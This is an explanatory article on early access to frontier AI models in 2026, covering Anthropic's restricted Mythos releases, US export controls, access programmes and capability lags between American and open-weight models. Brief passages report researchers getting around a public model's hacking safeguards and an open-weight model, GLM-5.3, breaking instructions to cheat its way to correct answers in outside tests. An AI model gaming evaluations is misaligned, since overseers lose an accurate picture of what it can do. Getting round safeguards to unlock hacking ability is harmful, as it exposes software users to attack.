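# Early access to frontier AI and relative national advantage

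## What early access is and the argument that it gives a national advantage

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability in existence at a given date. Early access is permission to use such a model before others can use it or an equally capable one. Early access became a concern for governments in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. Mythos finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. Anthropic first gave it to a small group of organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, through Project Glasswing. Two weeks later Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, said that all relevant institutions should have the technology to avoid "competitive distortions", as Bloomberg reported in *Mythos Access Must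 Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). In June the US government temporarily kept foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models.

Nagel's complaint assumes that a country that gets a model first gains something that those who get it later don't. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the model being good.

### Ways of holding a model

A model's developer is always its first user. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) define an internally deployed model by what staff use it for: AI research, engineering, producing training data and other work that shapes the developer's own operations. They include models already on sale, since staff can also use a public model to run experiments. The relevant period for national advantage is when staff can use a model that nobody outside the company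 can. Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development, and the company estimated that it made them four times as productive on average. This period of exclusive use could get longer. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer about what laboratories would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected the laboratories to keep them internal, and only a fifth expected public deployment.

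Governments may get access next, as testers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the US government a model with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. The government also helps choose those partners. They receive the model through a restricted release, in which the developer makes it available only to approved organisations, as Anthropic did in Glasswing.

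General release means that anyone in a country the developer serves can use the model, usually for a fee and over the internet. The model stays on machines that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can cut users off, and a government can force it to. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes such a case from June 2026, when the US Department of Commerce required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

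An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and its release cannot be reversed. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, the operator of a hosted model can monitor, throttle, revoke, patch and retire it after release. Once people have copied and altered a model's weights, the developer can do none of these things to the copies.

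### The exclusive window and relative advantage

Early access matters between countries only while it is exclusive, from a country's first use of a capability until a rival can use an equal one from any source. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical model of release policies, lists the sources open to a determined rival when a developer withholds a model: independent development, theft, leaks, purchase through intermediaries, a competitor's release, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The quickest of these ends the exclusive period, possibly long before the developer releases the model.

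Commey also defines the substitute by task, so one model can have several windows. Mosk (2026) reports in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test in which models write working attacks on software flaws. The strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 38.1 and 40.7. A spy agency would not have accepted either public model as a substitute, but a bank that wanted help drafting loan documents probably would have, so the bank would have had no window.

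Relative advantage is one country's gain minus its rival's gain, so it can be zero even when both gain a great deal. In espionage or war, relative advantage matters most. In banking, a country's own gain matters separately from its relative advantage, but the complaints of 2026 treated the two as the same. A German bank that cannot check its systems with the best tool is worse off than it could be, whatever American banks are doing. It suffers a competitive distortion only if American banks' better security or cheaper operations take business from it or lead attackers to target it instead.

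Early access is often confused with building the model or owning its developer. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. It compares this to air power, in which a country can buy foreign fighters or fly from a borrowed carrier, but its partner can cut it off. Britain has had early access to an American model without any such control. China builds its own models, but its firms still had nothing equal to Mythos when Glasswing began. A foreign shareholder in the developer gets a share of the profits but no earlier use of the model.

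Wide adoption is the easiest of the three to confuse with access. In his speech *Already here, not yet everywhere*, Nagel (2026) recalled that firms at first installed electric motors without reorganising production around them, and that early productivity gains were limited. Those firms had access to electricity but lacked absorption, which is the work of turning access into routine, effective use through staff, data, procedures, procurement and law.

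### The argument in four premises

Anthropic has made the case for national advantage, though it is an interested party because it sells the models and campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Its *2028* (2026) imagines that a Chinese laboratory had reached the level of Mythos before an American one. Beijing would have had "first access" to a tool for finding software flaws and could have used it against American infrastructure. The company argues that a regime that controls such a capability can field it "in weeks, not years", and that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Most of this concerns who builds the best model, a broader question than who may use it first. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that firms in a state without access lose defences against a rising threat and also lose productivity relative to competitors who kept the model.

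Both versions need the same four premises.

1. A gap in access exists: one country can use a model, and its rival can use neither that model nor an equal one.
2. The country with access can put the model to use before the gap closes.
3. The gain is relative: the rival does not share it in equal measure.
4. The gain outlasts the gap.

There is no gap in access for a given task if the rival has an adequate substitute, however it was obtained. Formal restrictions are therefore weak evidence of a gap. An export ban creates no gap if the rival has already stolen the model, and a model on open sale can still leave one if the rival's firms are not allowed to buy it.

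Use in time depends on a race, which Commey writes as

$$T_P < \min(T_S, \tau).$$

Here $T_P$ is the time at which the chosen recipients finish deploying the model, $T_S$ the time at which the adversary gets a substitute, and $\tau$ the date of public release. Commey treats $T_P$ and $T_S$ as random, with constant rates $\mu$ and $\lambda_S$ per year. The chance that the recipients win is then

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

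Commey's baseline rate for the adversary is 0.95 a year, an average wait of about 1.05 years. If public release comes after three months, an agency that needs three months on average to deploy the model has a 57% chance of finishing inside the window. If it needs a year on average, the chance is 20%. The adversary's rate is an assumption, not a measurement, but the comparison shows why Anthropic's argument depends so heavily on "weeks, not years". If procurement alone takes a year, most short windows give little or no advantage.

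The premise that the gain is relative is false when the rival gains as much as the leader from spillovers, which are benefits or harms from one party's use that reach others. The best direct evidence so far, from Mosk's study, is mixed. Relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. So a gap existed, and the firms with early access used it in time. But Mosk counts flaws by the firm that makes the software, and many of those firms sell operating systems, browsers and network equipment abroad. Foreign customers who install the repairs benefit too.

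The last premise fails if the rival, once it has the model, soon catches up by making the same repairs or discoveries. Some gains don't need this premise, because a spy who copies a weapon design during a three-month window, for example, keeps the design. Other gains vanish at once, such as a trading signal that stops making money when every bank can compute it. A decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, requires the gain to compound, and none of the four premises implies that it will. All four could also be true of an advantage too small to notice.

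### Hard cases

A country's companies might hold a model that its government agencies are not allowed to use. This could happen in the United States, because Order 14409 is voluntary and expressly creates no licensing or permitting requirement. The country would then have early access only through the companies' staff. It may gain a good deal from their faster research, but its air force gains nothing until it can use the model too. The national advantage therefore depends on who in the country has access and what work they use it for. A government's power to compel companies to share a model is also valuable, but the government does not have access until it uses that power.

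Britain was in nearly the opposite position in the spring of 2026, with early access for testing but not for repair. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates advanced models, received early access to Mythos Preview and compared it with earlier systems on the same hacking tests, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. In late May, the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said that British banks still could not check their systems with it and that the matter seemed stuck in the process with the US administration, as Reuters reported in *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (2026). Testing lets a government warn its banks about what is coming, but a warning does not fix the flaws. Even the testing depends on American consent. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out in October that the US administration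 had still not published its framework for frontier models, so outsiders could not tell whether it barred developers from sharing them with other governments.

An American bank's subsidiary in Frankfurt is harder, because there are two sensible ways to assign it to a country, both in use in 2026. Anthropic's rule against Chinese companies goes by ownership and covers majority Chinese-owned firms wherever they operate. US export law generally goes by place of incorporation, so a subsidiary incorporated in Germany counts as a foreign person even if an American bank owns all of it. There were similar cases in Britain, where only a very small number of banks had access to Mythos by July, mainly the British operations of American lenders, according to a government adviser in a report that Euronext carried. Whether that was British access depends on the gain in question. Extra profit goes to the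 American parent, while safer payments and deposits benefit British customers and the British financial system. It seems best to assign each type of gain separately rather than assign the whole subsidiary to one country.

If two countries receive the same model on the same day and one has far better engineers, that country will gain more, perhaps for years. But neither had early access, so the whole difference comes from absorption, meaning how well each country puts the model to use. Such a difference, however large, cannot support the argument for early access. It can weaken the argument, because a country with a head start may still lose to one that adopts AI faster. Anthropic concedes that China could overcome an American lead in models by integrating near-frontier systems faster and selling cheap AI widely abroad.

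### Two worked examples

Suppose the banks in countries A and B run their own software, and each country's software has 1,000 flaws that an attacker could use. Each country repairs 40 flaws a month with existing tools and 100 with the new model. Country A gets the model immediately, and country B gets it three months later.

| End of month | Repaired in A | Repaired in B | A's relative advantage |
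|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 120 | 180 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 820 | 180 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Both countries become safer throughout, but A still pulls ahead by 180 repairs. Once the window ends, B works at A's speed, so the lead stays the same for another seven months and shrinks only when A runs out of flaws to repair. If new code added 50 flaws a month on each side, A would need 20 months to clear its stock, and the lead would hold until then. A three-month window can therefore produce a temporary advantage that lasts several times as long as the window.

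In a variant of this example, the banks of both countries run the same commercial software. A finds 300 flaws in its three months and reports them to the vendor, which sends the repairs to all its customers at the same time. Both countries' banks benefit equally, so A gains no relative advantage even though only A had the model. That result depends on A reporting every flaw. If its intelligence service withholds 30 of them and protects A's own banks by other means, B's banks remain exposed to 30 flaws that A's spies know about.

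## Who could use the restricted models of 2026, and when

Access to Mythos in 2026 was less orderly than in those two examples, where country A gets the model on one day and country B gets it on another. Some American institutions had it from the spring, lost it in June and got it back two weeks later, while most foreign banks could not apply for it until October.

### Project Glasswing, April to June

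Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April with eleven named partners, all American. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists four large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, without naming them. Many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the launch, so their exclusive window opened in about March. Anthropic covered the early use with up to $100 million in credits, after which it planned to charge $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

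Anthropic said it held the model back for security reasons. It did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs, and it wanted the makers of widely used software to fix flaws in their products before similar models spread. But it wrote in the same announcement that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. National advantage was therefore part of the company's thinking from the start, even though it described its partners by the importance of their software.

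JPMorgan was the only bank on the public list, but Bank of America had also been in Glasswing from the beginning, a source told Reuters in a report that the Cyprus Mail carried in late April. Other US banks had since said that they had access to the model too. Anthropic planned to admit European and British banks next. One person familiar with the plan expected this within days, and another thought it might take weeks. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain, Ireland and Northern Europe, confirmed the plan for British banks on Bloomberg Television, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. The plan was then delayed, and British banks were still waiting in late May.

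On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new group included suppliers of power, water and health care, as well as software vendors whose code governments rely on. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it got the model. A foreign member that met them immediately had the model for ten days before the US government intervened.

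The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, seems to have received access 11 days before the American order of 12 June and lost it that day, according to SoftwareSeni's *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*. This source is a software company's blog, so the exact dates may be wrong.

### The executive order and the Commerce letter

On the day of the expansion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for the voluntary 30-day government preview. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to help decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model" to which the scheme applies. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to work out the details. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, says that a May draft had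 allowed the government up to 90 days for the preview and that some industry officials had wanted 14.

The order published in the Federal Register plainly favors domestic users. The Department of Homeland Security must help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The order doesn't exclude foreign partners, but it makes no provision for them.

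A week later Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block most hacking and some biological work. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted, went to Glasswing members "in collaboration with the US government".

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put both under export control on Friday 12 June, in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Other companies selling similar products have no new duty. The department can send such a letter without first doing what it normally does, which is to publish a rule for all exporters that says which goods need a licence for which destinations.

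*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds for the department's letter. A 2018 statute lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The letter went beyond those countries to cover every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

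To reach that result, the department had to claim for the first time that an AI model is a controlled technology and that remote use is an export. An earlier rule had covered only model weights, and the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that a foreigner who runs software over the internet receives no copy of it, so nothing has been exported. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, but the department lifted the controls before a court ruled on the claim.

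The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but they lost the models too because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*. The order covered a French engineer in Chicago as well as one in Paris, and an internet address shows only roughly where a user is, not the user's nationality. Anthropic's weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

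The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards and could reach the model's full hacking ability. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. No public evidence settles who was right. An attack on Fable's safeguards would have been a real concern because Fable was on sale to anyone, but American criminals could have used the same attack.

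### The exemptions and the withdrawal

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but not Fable 5, which remained unavailable to everyone. According to Nordqvist's *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* (2026), more than 100 companies and institutions were due to get Mythos back, many of them large American corporations. The administration did not publish how it chose them.

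This made access depend on a person's employer instead of their nationality. A German engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 again, but an American engineer could not if their employer, such as a German bank, was not on the list. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, but Lutnick attached conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company failed to meet its commitments.

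After the licence requirement was withdrawn, Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 did not. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company restored access to Mythos 5 "for a set of US organizations" following the government's approval. Foreigners no longer needed a licence, but that change did not restore access for the foreign members of Glasswing.

The preference for American organisations may have lasted until October. Until then, only some verified US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, the next version, according to *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. In its own description of the 5.1 release, Anthropic mentions "a small set of vetted organizations" but no country. The forum summary fits what is known about British banks in July, when the few with access were mainly arms of American lenders. But the summary is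 second-hand, and some foreign organisation may well have had Mythos 5.1 without saying so.

### OpenAI's preview and the trusted-partner list

OpenAI released its own new model under similar limits on 26 June. At the government's request, it first gave about 20 partners a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models it planned to put on general sale within weeks. OpenAI said it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which suggests the government was being notified. But according to The Next Web (2026), Bloomberg reported that the government was approving access customer by customer, which would give it a veto.

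Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its own participation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's position. OpenAI still objected to the process as a long-term default, saying that it keeps the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. The fuller text in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* adds "global partners" to that list. OpenAI had a commercial interest in objecting, since it loses sales in any week that it can't sell its best model, but the objection is correct about the effect on foreign defenders.

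In July the argument shifted from individual releases to which companies could have access. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter told CNBC the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies were selected through a government programme called Gold Eagle, for both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. Until then the laboratories had chosen their partners themselves. The White House denied that it approves releases and said that participation was voluntary. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America and reported confusion outside the administration about the programme.

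Both accounts could be true. Trump's order is voluntary, so a developer may decline to take part. But refusing would be hard a few weeks after the Commerce Department had shut down a competitor's best models with one letter, and Anthropic had regained its foreign customers partly by promising to cooperate on future models. It is less clear how often the government used its influence to keep a particular company off a list, because neither the names of rejected applicants nor the criteria are public.

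### Access from October to December

Anthropic loosened its rules in steps. In August it built Mythos 5 into Claude Security, its code-scanning product, and said the model would soon reach its partners' security tools, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a larger change on 6 October, when the company merged Glasswing with an older scheme for vetted security workers and invited applications for Mythos 5.1 and later models.

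The merged programme has three tiers, and all of them include Mythos. They differ in how much hacking work the model will do for the user.

- Defense Access covers tasks such as responding to attacks and confirming flaws. Organisations and individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide in two days.
- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and the writing of attack tools. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 approved users each, and the target is two weeks.
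- Specialized Access covers attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfer networks. Each organisation can have up to 25 users, and there is no target date for a decision.

Anthropic vets each member of the top tier together with the US government, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. Existing Glasswing members moved into that tier. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* state no nationality limit. Applicants can prove their identity with a passport or a national identity card, and government teams may apply. A bank in Frankfurt can therefore seek the Defense tier on the same published terms as a bank in Ohio, unless it is excluded under a separate Anthropic rule, such as the one for Chinese-owned firms. If it wants the least restricted version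 to test an interbank payment system, the US government takes part in the decision.

On 9 November Anthropic replaced both models with version 5.2. Fable 5.2 is open to all users, and organisations apply for Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). The two still share one underlying model. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. So for most work outside hacking and biology, a foreign user without Mythos loses very little. Both models cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, about a third of the price set for Mythos Preview in April.

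Since 30 November, verified US public-sector security teams have been able to use Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud that US citizens operate (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). GovCloud is the first region where customers may use Mythos for work that falls under US arms-export rules. The government got this access almost eight months after JPMorgan's became public, partly because of its trouble with Anthropic, which the Pentagon still had on a blacklist in June.

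OpenAI's strongest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is on general sale, so a foreign ministry or bank can use it wherever OpenAI does business. It is less clear who can use GPT-6 Cyber, its specialised security model. If CNBC's July account of OpenAI's Daybreak security programme still holds, the US government has a say in who joins it.

Neither the published programme rules nor the executive order gives a foreign government or bank a right to access that the US government or the developer cannot withdraw. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Mythos, and foreign organisations can apply for it, but Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and Lutnick kept his power to reimpose the export controls. American customers have no permanent right either. They are much less likely to be the target of an export control, but they still lost access to the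 models in June.

The next model will probably bring a new gap in access. In late November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 remain available, but Anthropic's own staff or a small set of partners could use a stronger successor well before a foreign bank can buy access to it.

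| Date in 2026 | Institution | Country | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven named partners, with JPMorganChase the only bank | United States | Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | More than 40 unnamed software organisations | Not published | Mythos Preview |
| April | Bank of America and other large banks | United States | Mythos Preview |
| Spring | AI Security Institute, for testing | Britain | Mythos Preview |
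| About 1 June | ENISA, until 12 June | European Union | Mythos |
| From 2 June | About 150 organisations, after security checks | More than 15 | Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | General public | Wherever Anthropic sells | Fable 5 |
| 9 June | Glasswing members | Several | Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | No customers | None | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | More than 100 trusted partners | United States | Mythos 5 |
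| 26 June | About 20 partners | Not published | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 1 July | General public | Wherever Anthropic sells | Fable 5 |
| By July | A very small number of banks, mostly American-owned | Britain | Mythos |
| 6 October | Vetted security teams and individuals | No limit stated | Mythos 5.1 |
| 9 November | General public | Wherever Anthropic sells | Fable 5.2 |
| 9 November | Vetted security and life-science users | No limit stated | Mythos 5.2 |
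| 30 November | Public-sector security teams, in GovCloud | United States | Mythos 5.2 |

### Security reasons and national effects

American officials consistently cited security as their reason. The Commerce Department pointed to foreign military intelligence, and on the day it lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. But some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to shut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to have its own AI.

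The June shutdown itself is poor evidence that Washington wanted to favour American business. It cut off American customers too and stopped an American company from selling its best product anywhere. Officials may not have expected Anthropic to switch the models off for everyone, but the department left the order in force for two weeks after the company did.

The exemptions are better evidence of national preference. If the worry was Chinese or Russian intelligence, a Dutch power company or a Canadian bank was not obviously a greater risk than many of the American firms that regained access to Mythos on 26 June. The US government knows its own infrastructure operators and can vet them quickly, which probably explains some of the delay for allied institutions. This innocent explanation would be easier to accept if the government had published its criteria or a date by which those institutions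 could expect a decision.

The export order drew most of the protest but created very little of the gap between countries. From 12 to 26 June neither American nor foreign customers could use Mythos 5. Approved American organisations then had access for four days before the licence requirement for foreigners was lifted. Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners mattered far more. Banks it never picked, including American community banks as well as foreign banks, could not apply for Mythos until 6 October, 26 weeks after JPMorgan was named as a partner.

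The wait was shorter for work other than security. From 9 June, nine weeks after the Glasswing announcement, anyone in a country that Anthropic serves could use the same underlying model under the name Fable 5, except for 19 days when it was unavailable to everyone.

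## How long the leading country's models stay ahead

The first premise of the argument for national advantage is that the leading country's models are better than the alternatives available abroad. A foreign bank that waited until October for Mythos, for example, was behind American banks only if it had no equally good model to use in the meantime. Researchers can test this premise by comparing models' scores and release dates. Most independent estimates for 2026 put the best Chinese or open-weight models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Much of that range comes from differences in how evaluators measure the lag, not disagreement about the models.

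### How to count a lag

A capability lag is the time between one model reaching a level of capability and a follower's model reaching it. It runs from the release of the earliest leading model that scored at least as high as the follower's model to the release of the follower's model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, scores models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. Of these two, only Gemini 3 Pro scored at least as high as Kimi K2.6, so the lag is five months.

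The same three scores support equally well the claim that Kimi K2.6 was about as good as GPT-5. Counting from GPT-5's release gives a lead of more than eight months.

Epoch found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because it treats an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the many recalculations Epoch made of the index from random resamples of the test results. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag rose to six months. The six-month figure is probably the better guide to how long the leader's advantage stays exclusive,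 because a rival needs a model that is actually as good.

The gap in score averaged 8 points over the same period, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. This gap measures how much better the leader is at a given time, rather than how many months the follower takes to match the leader's earlier score. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at that rate.

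Percentages are less useful because nobody can turn them into months without knowing how fast scores are rising. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap between the two countries' top models at around 3%, the lowest on record. That doesn't necessarily mean near parity, since Epoch's 8-point gap was only about 5% of the leading model's score.

Epoch's study compares open-weight models with closed ones, which outsiders can use only on the developer's terms. It doesn't compare China with the United States, although in 2026 the two comparisons gave similar results because the best open-weight models were Chinese and the best closed ones were American. The results can differ because a study of open-weight models leaves out closed Chinese models and includes American open-weight ones. This made little difference in the spring, when Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6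 Plus scored 149.1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 140.8, both below Kimi K2.6.

### Public tests and private tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares the two countries directly. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had seen, on nine benchmarks in hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It assumed that model $i$ solves task $j$ with probability

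$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's capability and $\delta_j$ the task's difficulty, and chose the values that best fit the results. After rescaling, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. Every 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task, so a gap of 460 multiplies them by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

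CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, and two of them used non-public questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% on three sets of competition mathematics, within four points of GPT-5.5. But it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on abstract puzzles from a mostly secret set, and 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another language.

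Two reasons favor the longer estimate of the lag. First, developers can train on questions that resemble a public test, deliberately or not, and Epoch AI warns that open-weight developers seem to do this more, so its own four-month estimate may be too short. Second, the mathematics tests were too easy to separate the models, since both scored close to full marks. DeepSeek's own technical paper put its model three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

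A similar disagreement followed in June, when the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of two Anthropic models from that spring, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on the private software test and matched GPT-5.2, then six months old, overall.

### The lag in hacking ability

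Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its hacking skill. The best-documented study of the lag in hacking is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. It uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically literate novice could do to ones that need over ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like a model five months older.

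The second kind of test is a simulated network that the model must break into step by step. The main one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI concluded from the two kinds of test that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

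AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and a model that can hack may still stall because it loses track of a long plan. The networks also have no defenders responding to attacks. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the measured lag is probably slightly too long. More importantly, the followers in this study were catching up with models from before Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that the result did not predict whether they would match April's jump.

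Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, was an early test of that. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into full exploits, which let an attacker run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 turned none into full exploits. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps against 28.5 for the American leaders, though it finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, so the comparison reflects what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer gets.

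Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August and did much better. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own figures, in which the model scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, and 54.4% at building exploits, against 78.0%. A developer's own figures need some discounting, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes outside tests in which the model broke instructions to reach some of its results. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate hacking index built by Epoch and reported on 16 October that GLM-5.3 was at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

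The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026), found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new and better-defended networks. Mythos 5 is from June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, a lag of four to five months. AISI thinks the gap "has broadly held" since July.

Evaluators disagree about whether the lag is shrinking over the longer term. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divided recent AI history into three eras and measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and about five to six months to match the first strong models for long, independent work. The firm concluded that the time halves with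 each era, but three eras are few data points, and the firm chose its tests partly by taste. Epoch AI used one index throughout and found that the lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The lag has probably shortened for hacking since 2025, but the evidence doesn't clearly show whether it has shortened or grown for general ability.

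### Models that nobody outside has used

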